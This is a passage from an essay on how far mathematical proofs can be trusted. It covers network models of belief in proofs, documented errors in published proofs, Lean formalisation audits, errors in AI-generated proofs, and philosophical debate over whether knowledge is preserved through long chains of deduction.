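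Viteri and DeDeo use the word "abduction" for support that runs backwards, from a conclusion to the claims behind it. Abduction never appears in the proof itself, but people use it to judge proofs. As an extreme case, Aaronson suggests in *Incompleteness ex machina* that he might already be 99.99999% confident that e + π is irrational (here e is the mathematical constant), so a proof would hardly raise his confidence, because it might contain an undiscovered error. For someone that confident, the theorem supports the proof more strongly than the proof supports it.

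The simulations used 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, ranging from the Pythagorean theorem to the four-colour theorem. For comparison, the first version of the study added four texts written by people: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Spinoza's *Ethics*, a philosophical work laid out like a geometry text. The final version replaced Spinoza with an algebra textbook and a recent research paper, for a total of five.

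When the error rate is 0.5, the links carry no information, and belief in the theorem stays at one half. As the rate falls, belief jumps at roughly 0.1 and is close to 1 by 0.01. At 0.01, belief in the final theorem exceeded 0.99 in 36 of the 48 Coq proofs and 0.999 in 21. The lowest figure, 0.932, was for a method of finding greatest common divisors. The four-colour theorem reached 0.989, even though its network has 12,407 claims and a simple chain of that length would be flawless with a probability of about 10^−54 at the same error rate.

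Viteri and DeDeo call the jump an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with sudden changes in physical systems. Influence along any one path weakens exponentially with its length, but the number of paths between two claims can grow exponentially with the distance between them. Where the growth in paths balances the weakening, claims can affect each other at any distance. This can happen in proofs, though not in a simple chain, because some claims are reused so heavily. In the Coq proof of the four-colour theorem, a claim most often rests on three others, while a few claims support hundreds of times as many as the average claim does.

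Doubt can spread through a network of claims as easily as belief. Proofs limit this because they contain modules, groups of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest. In Euclid, one module consists mainly of the results on incommensurable lengths in Book X. Viteri and DeDeo found it far easier to reverse a reader's verdict on claims within one module than on the same number of claims scattered across the proof. A reader can therefore settle one part of a proof while still doubting another. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that small, repairable errors are more likely in the middle of a module and serious ones at the bottlenecks where modules meet, but they had no collection of faulty proofs on which to test this. If they are right, checkers should spend more time on the bottlenecks.

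They also found that a reader can trust one direction of support too much. In the four-colour network, with an error rate of 0.1 for forward steps, belief in the proof at first rises above 90% as the reader's trust in backward support increases. But when that trust passes about 0.99, belief starts to fall, and at 0.9999 it is below 90% again. If a reader relies that heavily on whether the conclusion seems plausible, a moment's doubt about the conclusion is enough to make them doubt everything beneath it, and the evidence from the axioms is then too weak to reverse this. Too much trust in forward steps has a similar effect. A reader who comes to doubt an early claim also doubts everything built on it, and the plausibility of the later results isn't enough to restore belief.

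### Belief and truth in the model

The jump describes how belief might form, but the model ignores whether the steps are valid, so a faulty proof with the same network would produce the same confidence. Viteri and DeDeo admit that a flawed argument can have many plausible consequences and lead mathematicians to believe it "incorrectly but explosively".

In the runs that show the jump, the reader began by believing each claim with probability 0.75. The rule for changing one's mind also treats belief and disbelief alike, so a reader who began at 0.25 would end up nearly certain that the claims were false. The links bring the claims into agreement with one another, but the reader's initial belief determines whether they agree on "true" or "false".

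The simulated belief in a proof can depend on how the proof is presented, even in ways that would hardly affect a mathematician's trust in it. For Wiles's proof, the simulated belief reached only 0.941, which Viteri and DeDeo attribute partly to Wiles not mentioning common lemmas every time he used them. This left the network without the heavily reused claims that create extra paths.

Still, support from consequences can be good evidence. Suppose that a false lemma would lead to a visibly wrong result half the time. Each correct result then doubles the odds that the lemma is true, and ten separate ones multiply the odds by 1,024. This works only if people know the results are correct on grounds other than the lemma. If they believe the results because of the lemma, the odds should not change. The model does not distinguish these two cases. It explains fairly well why mathematicians feel sure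 of long proofs, but whether their confidence is justified depends on how much of the support is independent.

### Long derivations and short ones

Decades earlier, the mathematician Philip J. Davis had accepted that small chances of error add up along a chain of steps. In *Fidelity in Mathematical Discourse*, Davis (1972) concluded that deriving a theorem or verifying a proof has "only probabilistic validity", whether a person or a machine does it. He thought that mathematics was like an experimental science in some respects, and that it avoids chaos because people can repeat their work and usage corrects itself. He also foresaw derivations so long that the probabilistic nature of their results would be an integral part of mathematics.

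Validity has no degrees, as Reid insisted, but Davis was right that verification is fallible, and his remark about repetition fits the calculation for independent checks. He was less convincing when he said that, compared with "cosmic probabilities", the error probabilities of people and machines are of roughly the same order of magnitude. A person's slips are scattered over the steps, so the risk grows with the length of the proof. A program that applies a rule correctly will normally do so the millionth time as well. If it applies the rule wrongly, it may do so wherever the same situation comes up, so its errors are extremely clustered. The main doubt is then about the program, and it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of steps.

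Pelc, a computer scientist, uses this difference in a thought experiment in which every published theorem has a derivation of at most 1,000 steps from the axioms of set theory, where citing an earlier theorem counts as one step. Journals would require authors to submit these derivations, and an assistant would run them through a short, public checking program. Each theorem that passed would get a certificate number for later authors to cite. Anyone could then trust a theorem to the extent that they trusted five things: the axioms, the rules of inference, the program, the hardware and the assistant's honesty. If their doubt about each were 0.001, their confidence in the theorem should be at least 0.995. A person checking 1,000 steps, with a 0.001 chance of error at each, would finish without a mistake only 37% of the time.

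The added confidence would be in the theorem but not necessarily in the author's ordinary proof, since nobody would have checked that this proof matched the one given to the program. Pelc thinks the confidence would be most useful to a mathematician who needs an obscure result but has no time to read its long proof. If the program rejected a proof, the author would only know to look for the mistake and try again.

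Pelc did not believe that any of this was available for deep theorems. He was arguing against the philosopher Jody Azzouni, who held that ordinary proofs convince mathematicians because they indicate derivations that a machine could check. Pelc replied that a derivation can add to confidence only if someone could, at least in theory, check it. He set a generous limit on length by imagining every particle in the observable universe checking one step about every 10^−43 seconds, the shortest meaningful interval of time, until the universe ran down. Nobody had shown that Fermat's Last Theorem had a derivation within that limit. Pelc left open whether one existed, but held that those who drew confidence from such a derivation had to show that it was short enough.

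Confidence must therefore come from somewhere else, and Pelc looked for its source with a second thought experiment. You win $10,000 if a theorem survives the next year and lose $10,000 if it is convincingly refuted. Pelc would take the bet on the Pythagorean theorem, and on the Riemann mapping theorem although he had never seen a proof of it. He would decline it on a result he had just written up himself, a brilliant student's newly published thesis, a forgotten graph theory paper from 1970, and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. His reasons are good and mostly concern how many people have examined or used the result. But the bets are a poor measure of his confidence. Because the stakes are even, anyone who cared only about the average outcome would accept whenever they thought a refutation within the year was less likely than not.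 Pelc surely thought that about his own theorem, and he declined partly because $10,000 is a lot for a professor to lose.

His main example has since been overtaken, though he had said that his conclusion applied only to the state of knowledge at the time. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising a different proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, reported in September that an internal Anthropic model had formalised a complete one in Lean. It follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Richard Taylor. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, it took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines. Lean's logic is not set theory, but Pelc allowed for other standard systems. One line can stand for many elementary steps, but a proof that computers have checked is still far inside his limit. The finished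 proof uses about 29,500 separate theorems, or about 440 lines for each, so it looks rather like the archive he imagined, with short derivations that cite earlier ones.

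## How often do accepted proofs turn out to be wrong?

Nobody has measured this properly. The rates used so far, one error in 1,000 steps and one fatal error in 20, are invented, and there is little data to replace them. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many cases but finds little beyond anecdote on how often published proofs fail. It reports that wrong proofs of true theorems seem far more common than false theorems. The few counts that exist, most of them from 2026, fit this pattern. Small slips are common even in the best journals, but false main theorems that nobody can repair look rare.

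### Three famous cases

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem. He supposed that every country on a map except one was already coloured, and gave a method for freeing a colour for the last one. The hard case is a country whose five neighbours use all four colours. Kempe swapped red and yellow throughout one connected patch of the map and, at the same time, red and green throughout another. Either swap alone leaves neighbouring countries with different colours, but in 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which doing both gives two neighbours the same colour.

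The mistake in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem stood for eleven years. According to *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022), a mistake in a second proof from the same period stood for just as long. Heawood used part of Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough for any map. The four colour theorem was true, and its computer-assisted proof of 1976 uses Kempe's colour exchanges.

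Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in a 2014 essay about why he had turned to proof assistants. One was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which much of his later work relied on. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky found the mistake in 1999–2000 while lecturing on the material, with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking every step. He could not save the lemma as stated, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for all the applications. He published the corrected argument in 2006.

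The other error was worse, because the theorem was false. Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a result about representing topological spaces by algebraic structures. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the result could not be true. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky believed the theorem until 2013. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be right.

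The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture knew that they had not finished checking it. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof, which Hales completed with his student Samuel Ferguson and announced in 1998, consisted of about 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After several years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the written part in 2005.

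The 99% figure was a judgement. Nobody had a record of how a hundred comparable proofs had fared, as Hume's advice about track records would require. The referees were right to be confident in this case. Hales and about twenty colleagues rewrote the whole proof for proof assistants and finished in 2014. During that work, they published a list of errors in the original proof, none of which undermined the theorem.

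### Rough estimates

The best-known estimate is still Lamport's, that a third of published papers contain errors. In Bayer and colleagues' collection, he calls these errors significant. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly gave a higher estimate. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Richard Hamming recalled Boas saying that most new results were true but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". This is one man's impression, reported second-hand, though Boas had seen an unusual number of papers.

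The same essay repeats a story of Gian-Carlo Rota's about the edition of David Hilbert's collected papers. The publishers found the originals full of errors, some serious, and hired the young Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took her three years. According to Rota, she could repair everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis. Hilbert was not a typical author, and Rota may have embellished the story, but it does describe someone checking a whole body of work rather than only the papers already under suspicion.

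Known errors are a biased sample. Someone can expose a false theorem by finding a counterexample, without reading the proof. If the theorem is true, no counterexample exists, and the only way to discover that the proof is wrong is to read it. So the known cases probably leave out more wrong proofs of true theorems than of false ones, and the real imbalance between the two may be even greater than the anecdotes suggest. Counts of corrections and retractions also include only the errors that somebody found and reported, so a field with few corrections may be careful or may just have few readers.

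### What formalisation turns up

Formalisation can be used to check papers that nobody suspected of error. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated into Lean the main theorems, but not their proofs, from 50 papers the journal had published since 2020. They reviewed the translations by hand and then had AI models audit them. The audit found seven papers in which the theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing. An appendix lists nine papers with slips, or 18% of the sample, including those the human reviewers caught.

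Nearly all the slips are trivial. Manjul Bhargava's theorem about random polynomials fails in degree 2, so it needs the condition that the degree is at least 3. The theorem that settled a conjecture of Marton needs a certain set to be non-empty. In another paper a definition has "least" where it should have "greatest". No expert would have been misled for long, although a program that took the printed words literally would have been trying to prove something false. (The audit also found mistakes in 11 of the team's own translations, more than in the papers.)

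The team then invited others to supply formal proofs. Within seven weeks, AI provers and their developers had done so for 40 of the 50 theorems, with the missing assumptions restored. Those 40 theorems are true, so at most ten of the 50 corrected theorems could be false. There is no sign that any of the ten is false, and they may only be harder to formalise. The formal proofs do not show that the printed proofs were correct, because a formal proof can take a different route.

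The sample also favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean. Browning and colleagues sorted all 207 eligible papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean, then translated 36 of the 40 in the easiest group and none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. The sample includes 8 of the 13 papers on combinatorics but none of the 16 on topological groups and Lie groups. It is easier to leave out an assumption when a theorem depends on many specialised definitions, so 18% may be too low for the journal as a whole. The rate is probably higher at journals with less demanding referees.

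A second study, *PaperFormalizer* (2026), looked at proofs as well as statements. It presents a tool that reviews a paper, proposes repairs to its author and then proves the revised results in Lean. Its developers tried the tool on three of their own papers. In a paper on optimal transport, it proved all twelve results as printed. In one on neural causal models, 15 of 29 results needed some revision. The tool proved 20 of the 29 and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of them a main result. It neither proved nor refuted the other seven.

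The third paper, on estimating the effects of a treatment in extreme conditions, had the most serious errors. Five of its seven results did not hold as printed, including the central formula, which expresses the effect as a product of two limits. The tool's reviewer constructed an example that satisfies all the printed assumptions, but for which the formula gives 3/2 instead of the true effect, 3/4. The proof had relied on an unstated assumption. Three of the other faulty results rested on this formula, and their proofs also had errors of their own. The authors accepted weaker statements, and Lean then confirmed all seven results.

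The proportion of results needing revision was 0% in one paper, 52% in another and at least 71% in the third. These papers came from one research group and were chosen to demonstrate a tool, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate for mathematics or even for statistics. The tool also uses a stricter criterion for error than the audit of the *Annals*. It reports a result as wrong only if there is a counterexample that readers would not dismiss as degenerate, and several of the *Annals* slips concern degenerate cases. But the trials show that authors can overlook substantial errors in papers they know well and have proofread.

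### Does reuse expose errors?

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the *Annals* project, has argued since about 2019 that mathematicians accept some results because experts do, although nobody has checked the whole argument. One of his examples is a 2013 book by James Arthur that many number theorists relied on, although it depended on four papers by Arthur that had not appeared. In 2024 six other mathematicians supplied most of the missing material, leaving the book's classification dependent on one unproved statement.

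The classification of finite simple groups raises the same worry on a larger scale. Browning and colleagues note that nobody has formalised its proof, although several theorems in their sample depend on it. Experts announced in the early 1980s that the classification was complete, but the proof of one case had a large gap until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with about 1,200 pages. Anyone who used the theorem in the twenty years between was relying on a true result that nobody had fully proved.

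The usual reply is that mathematicians build on important theorems so often that a serious error would soon cause problems in later work. Zeilberger's remark about "leaves" addresses the other results, where an error does little harm because nobody reuses them. This reply has some merit. If each paper that used a false lemma had an independent 5% chance of exposing the error, it would go undetected through 60 such papers only about one time in 20.

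The case that Bayer and colleagues describe at greatest length counts against the reply. In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about repeatedly applying a function f that is defined and smooth on the whole complex plane but is not a polynomial. A domain is completely invariant if f maps it onto itself and maps no point outside it into it. According to the theorem, f has at most one such domain. The proof relied on the claim that, of any two disjoint domains without holes, at least one has a disconnected preimage. This is false even for e^z + z. Lasse Rempe-Gillen noticed the error about half a century later. The paper's methods could not repair it, and in 2022 it was again an open question whether the theorem is true.

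People had used the theorem throughout that time. Some later papers can be repaired by other means, but others, some of them 35 years old, lost their main results. Several authors had even adapted the faulty proof method to new problems without noticing the error.

Such heavy use could have missed the error because citing a theorem tests it only if the citation leads to something that people can check on other grounds. If Baker's theorem is true, it could never have led anyone to a false conclusion, however often they used it. Reuse can expose a false theorem, but it can expose a bad proof of a true theorem only if the people reusing the result also read the proof, and Voevodsky's experience suggests that even then they may miss the mistake. So the reply to Buzzard gives some reason to trust heavily used theorems, but much less reason to trust their published proofs.

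### Proofs written by machines

Readers have long used the quality of the writing to decide how closely to check a proof, because an author who uses the terms correctly and knows where the difficulties lie has usually understood the subject. Terence Tao has warned that this signal no longer works, since a language model can write a flawed argument fluently. In a 2025 interview he said that AI-written proofs can look flawless, and that their mistakes are hard to spot but often of a kind no person would make.

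The companies have had the same difficulty with their own output. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its model on ten research problems set by mathematicians who already had the answers. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged at least five of the model's attempts likely to be correct. It had at first thought another attempt was likely to be correct too, but that one turned out to be wrong.

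The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families, where a family may include a main result, consequences and alternative proofs. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*, OpenAI withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

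These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure mostly reflects how much people could check in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, put the number checked in Lean at 162, writing as if these were individual papers, which would be 22% of the release. But 162 is also 44% of the families, and Infobae reports Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, so the figure probably counts families. The share also varies with the sample. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 families about famous problems and listed 19 as having their headline result formalised. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts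 in his own area, number theory. Seven struck him as relevant and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

For the results without one, the most informative test so far is small. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Hilbert's papers show the same pattern in a less extreme form. It would be rash to extend it to hundreds of other manuscripts, because the eleven were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, if one manuscript in five had a fatal error, all eleven conclusions would still stand about one time in 12.

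The same notes include a warning about asking similar models to check each other. Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two constructions in representation theory agree, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review it. OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed the proof, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed it three more times without objecting. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. The three reviews were highly correlated, at least for this error, so they should have added little to anyone's confidence in the proof.

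Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to the whole enterprise. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading it, criticising it, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. They now argue that this process cannot keep up, because AI can produce proofs with almost no effort while human attention remains scarce. Some of the October manuscripts support them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have rejected it.

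If nobody can read a proof, only the failure of some consequence can reveal its errors. A Lean proof can still give good grounds for believing a theorem that nobody yet understands, so DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they say that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof at all. People have also begun to reuse the October results. Within weeks, Xie had applied a lemma from a manuscript about depth-three circuits to circuits of every fixed depth. Such reuse requires studying the lemma closely, which tests it better than citing it does.

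## Does knowledge survive a long chain of competent deductions?

Mathematicians normally say they know a theorem once they have followed a correct proof of it, although the small risks of a slip at each step add up over a long proof. Could someone start from a premise they know, make every step correctly, and still not know the conclusion?

### The closure principles

The even numbers are closed under addition, because adding two of them always gives another. Knowledge would be closed under deduction in the same sense if deducing something from what one knows always gave more knowledge. It isn't true that people know everything that follows from what they know, since they have never thought of most of it, and they may believe some of the rest out of wishful thinking. The usual principles therefore require the person to have made the deduction. Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction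 and Risk*, states two of them:

- Single-premise closure: if someone knows P, and comes to believe Q solely by competently deducing it from P, while still knowing P throughout, then they know Q.
- Multi-premise closure: if someone knows each of P1, …, Pn, and comes to believe Q solely by competently deducing it from them, while still knowing each of them throughout, then they know Q.

Replacing "knows" with "justifiably believes" gives the corresponding principles for justified belief, which Schechter considers more basic in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*. By a justified belief he means roughly one that a person holds responsibly, so it can be false.

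The condition that the person still knows P matters because people sometimes give up a premise when they see where it leads. Neither principle requires the person to know, as a further premise, that P entails Q. If they needed that premise to get from P to Q, they would need another one to get from those two to Q, and so on forever, as Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895.

Single-premise closure is multi-premise closure restricted to one premise. We can therefore reject multi-premise closure and keep single-premise closure, but not the reverse.

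### Many premises

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, which seems enough to justify believing that it will lose. By multi-premise closure, someone who believed this of every ticket could justifiably conclude that all the tickets will lose, despite knowing that one will win. The probability that k particular tickets all lose is 1 − k/1000, so it is 0.995 for five tickets, 0.5 for 500 and 0 for all 1,000.

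Some philosophers reply that statistics alone never justify believing that a ticket will lose. That reply doesn't help with the paradox of the preface, which David Makinson published in 1965. An author has good grounds for every claim in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that they are all true is only 0.049. The author seems justified in believing each claim but not in believing all of them together.

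The usual explanation is that a justified belief can have a small risk of being false but not a large one, and that the risks of the premises add up. Horowitz (2013), in *Doubt Accumulation and the Epistemic Validity of Logic*, argues that doubt accumulates whether or not we measure it by probabilities. If you have some doubt that team A will win one semi-final and some doubt that team C will win the other, you should have more doubt that A and C will meet in the final than you have about either semi-final.

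If P entails Q, then Q is at least as probable as P, so a valid deduction from a single premise adds no risk of error. Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox, therefore gave up the principle that we may rationally accept the conjunction of everything we rationally accept, but kept single-premise closure. This concession affects even modus ponens, which has two premises. If "A" and "if A then B" are independent and each has a probability of 0.92, the probability that both are true is only about 0.85, which is too low if a belief needs a probability of 0.9 to be justified.

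Others keep the multi-premise principle and accept its consequences. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, holds that people can know truths that are objectively improbable. On this view, an author who knows every claim in the book also knows their conjunction, even if the author's evidence makes it very improbable that they know it. Smith (2023), in *Risky belief*, defends the same principle for justified belief and accepts that people can be justified in believing something their evidence makes unlikely. That is hard to accept for the book, because the author could be justified in believing a conjunction that they ought to bet against at odds of 19 to 1.

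Most mathematical proofs start from premises that nobody seriously doubts, so the length of the chain is usually a greater worry than the number of premises. Single-premise closure would remove that worry, because if every competent deduction from a known premise gives knowledge, then so does a chain of a million such deductions.

### Luck in the deduction

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that single-premise closure is no safer than the other principle. What she considers the strongest argument against multi-premise closure has three premises:

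1. People can know many independent things that each have a small objective chance of being false. For example, I know that if I drop my pen it will land on the table, though physics may allow a tiny chance that it will pass through.
2. A belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.
3. If a belief had a high chance of being false, it is true only by luck.

If we join enough of the things in premise 1 together, the conjunction has a high chance of being false. By premises 2 and 3, nobody knows it, even if they competently deduced it from things they know. To turn this into an argument against single-premise closure, Lasonen-Aarnio needs two more premises:

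4. A deduction can be competent even if it had a small chance of going wrong.
5. A chance of reaching a false belief through a bad deduction threatens knowledge in the same way as a chance that the premise is false.

The risk in the premise and the risk in the deduction can then each be small enough for knowledge while their combination is too large. The deduction's risk still counts after it has succeeded, just as a climber who was likely to fall is still lucky after reaching the top.

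Her worked example assumes that a known belief must be true in at least 90% of the situations that could easily have arisen, and that a competent deduction must succeed in at least 90% of those situations. Someone who wants to join a basketball team believes, correctly, that in a week they will be about 175.9 cm tall. They have taken a hormone that had a 10% chance of making them grow by at least a centimetre. The team asks them to choose their height from a list of one-centimetre intervals, and they deduce that they will be at least 175 cm but less than 176 cm tall. There was also a 10% chance that they would choose an interval that doesn't follow from their belief. If the two risks are independent, the possibilities are as follows.

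| | Premise true | Premise false |
|---|---|---|
| Good deduction | 81% | 9% |
| Bad deduction | 9% | 1% |

The player ends up with a false belief about the interval in at least 18% of these cases. In another 1%, both errors occur and might cancel out. So the premise and the deduction each meet the 90% standard, but the conclusion doesn't.

A long deduction can threaten knowledge even when the premise is not in doubt. Suppose someone starts from a mathematical truth they know and makes no mistakes in 3,000 steps, despite a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each step. Their chance of doing this was only about 5%. Single-premise closure, applied 3,000 times, implies that they know the final theorem, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks they were too lucky to know it.

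We could avoid the problem by restricting closure to people who can't make mistakes in deduction. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that this would be like answering doubts about perception with a theory of people who never misperceive. Fallible people do learn things by deduction, and we want to know when they do.

Premise 5 is the crucial one, and *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* rejects it. In its main example, a rival has a chip put in the brain of a logician, Beth, while she sleeps. Whenever she starts a deduction, the chip has a 90% chance of making her get it wrong. The next morning she starts from something she knows, the chip happens to stay off, and she deduces Q exactly as she normally would. Intuitively, she knows Q, although she was very likely to go wrong.

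The explanation is that some kinds of luck don't prevent knowledge. An employee who happens to overhear his boss say that he will be fired is lucky to find out, but he does know it. Luck does prevent knowledge when someone looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes, because their belief that it is a barn could easily have been false. Beth is like the employee. She was lucky to form her belief in Q by a good deduction, but since P entails Q, that belief was at least as likely to be true as P was.

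Smith (2013), in *Two Notions of Epistemic Risk*, defends single-premise closure with a similar distinction. The first risk is that some reasoning will produce a false belief, and the second is that it will do so given that it produces this particular belief. In the basketball example, the first risk is at least 18%. But the player chooses the right-looking interval, 175 to 176 cm, only when the deduction is good, which is 90% of the time. The belief is true in 81 of every 90 such cases, so the second risk is 10%, the same as for the premise.

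This second kind of risk can't be all that matters in mathematics. A theorem could not have been false, so someone who guessed it by tossing a coin would have no risk of being wrong about that theorem, but they still wouldn't know it. The defender of closure can answer that the guesser made no competent deduction. But then it matters what competence requires, and by the 90% standard Beth's deduction wasn't competent either, so her case isn't an example of single-premise closure. The case is still a problem for Lasonen-Aarnio, because if Beth knows Q, a high chance of a bad deduction doesn't always prevent knowledge, and premise 5 is at least too strong.

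But Beth didn't know about the chip. If someone had told her beforehand, she should have hesitated to trust her deduction. Schechter's argument is about people who know they make mistakes.

### Suspecting a slip

Schechter's argument concerns justified belief, though he thinks that a similar one works for knowledge:

1. A thinker justifiably believes a premise, and deduces a conclusion from it by a very long series of small, competent single-premise steps. They have no other evidence about the conclusion or any of the intermediate results.
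2. People sometimes slip, and the thinker knows this, so they should think it likely that they have slipped somewhere.
3. Someone who should think this is not justified in believing the conclusion.
4. If every step had preserved justification, the thinker would be justified in believing the conclusion.
5. So at least one competent step did not preserve justification.

The thinker has made no mistake but can't be sure of that. Schechter finds the same worry in Hume and, before him, in Locke, who compared a long proof to a face reflected from one mirror to another, growing dimmer each time.

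Adding an obvious exception to the principle doesn't solve the problem of the long chain. With this exception, deduction would preserve justification unless the thinker has reason to believe that they did it badly. For example, if the world's twenty best logicians tell you that a rule you have just used is invalid, you should stop trusting the result, even if they are wrong. In the long chain, however, the thinker has reason to suspect a slip somewhere, but no reason to suspect any particular step.

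Williamson's treatment of the preface suggests a way to resist premise 3. The thinker's doubts might show only that they aren't justified in believing that they are justified, while their belief in the conclusion remains justified. Schechter answers with an example from Adam Elga. A pilot calculates which way to turn, then realises that the plane is high enough for lack of oxygen to have affected their reasoning without their noticing. Their reasoning is in fact unaffected and the calculation is correct, but it would still be irresponsible to rely on it without checking. This counts against saying that the pilot's belief is justified and that they merely have an excuse for checking it, because an excuse would only make checking acceptable, and here it would be wrong not to check.

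The altitude is evidence that the pilot may have misjudged what the figures support, but it isn't evidence against the heading or evidence that the figures don't support it. Schechter calls the effect of such doubt about one's own judgment "higher-order defeat". This effect makes premise 3 plausible, since a long chain of reasoning can also give someone good reason to think they have misjudged something.

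Another objection draws on David Lewis's argument that basic rules of reasoning would be incoherent if following them led us to distrust them. They would be like a consumer magazine that recommends toasters but rates a rival magazine as more reliable than itself. Schechter isn't sure what is wrong with this argument, but it hardly matters here, because a thinker can trust the rules completely and still wonder whether they have misapplied one.

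Schechter's own explanation is that the thinker's rational confidence drops a little with each step. Suppose it starts at 0.99, each step multiplies it by 0.999, and a belief is justified if the confidence is at least 0.9. (This ignores the chance that the conclusion is true despite a slip.) Confidence is 0.9002 after 95 steps and 0.8993 after 96, so step 96 fails to preserve justification. That step lowers confidence no more than the earlier ones did, and it fails only because we set the threshold at 0.9. If Schechter's argument succeeds, it refutes the claim that competent deduction *always* preserves justification, but it gives us no reason to distrust short deductions from well-supported premises.

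### When is the justification lost?

*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* accepts that the thinker should suspect a slip and that this suspicion can take away their justification for the conclusion. It rejects premise 4 because, even if every deduction gives its conclusion as much justification as its premise had, the thinker may lose some of that justification before making the next deduction.

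People often lose justification for a belief as their memory fades. Someone who sees a statue of a dog in a friend's garden is justified in believing that it is there. Years later they remember it only vaguely and should be less sure, but seeing the statue still justified the belief at the time. Suppose that Sue deduces B from A. Ten years later she seems to remember B and deduces C from it, ten years after that she deduces D from C, and so on. By the end she probably shouldn't trust her conclusion. But we can explain this by her justification fading between the deductions, so it is not evidence against closure. If the steps are a second apart, she loses much less justification each time, but the losses can still add up over a long enough chain.

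This fits a common way of stating the closure principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure* uses a version about a single moment, in which you know Q if you know P and believe Q because P implies it. This version doesn't imply that you will still know Q later.

The reply shows that Schechter's example doesn't prove that a step fails. I am less convinced by its explanation of where the losses come from.

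Suppose Sue writes every result down and makes all the deductions in one afternoon. Her memory is much less of a problem, but she may still have misjudged a step while looking at it. If she knows she does this once in 1,000 steps, she has a reason for slight doubt as soon as she makes the deduction, not just afterwards. *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* mentions this more direct argument in a note but sets it aside, because it is less obvious that merely knowing one is fallible removes justification during a competent deduction. That is true of a single step, where the loss would be too small to notice. But the losses must occur at some point in the chain, and memory doesn't seem to account for all of them.

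Horowitz's shorter answer is that closure is about applying rules correctly, so the possibility of applying them incorrectly is irrelevant. This would work if Schechter's thinker had made a mistake, but the thinker applied every rule correctly and still has reason to doubt the result. Horowitz's answer works only if closure concerns what the premises support, whether or not anyone can responsibly believe it.

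### Allowing for small losses

Lasonen-Aarnio suggests repairing both closure principles by adding the condition that the combined risk from the premises and the deduction is small enough. Competent deduction from known premises would then usually, but not always, give knowledge.

Roush (2017), in *Closure Failure and Scientific Inquiry*, asks how quickly things can get worse. Her measure is sensitivity, the probability that someone would not believe a statement if it were false. Suppose that q implies p, that a person's belief in q has a sensitivity of at least s, and that they rely on q for their belief in p. More precisely, if they did not believe q, then with probability at least z they would not believe p either, whatever else was true. If p is false, q must be false too. The person then probably doesn't believe q, and so probably doesn't believe p. Under a condition explained below,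 the sensitivity of their belief in p is at least s × z, and after m such steps it is at least

s × z^m.

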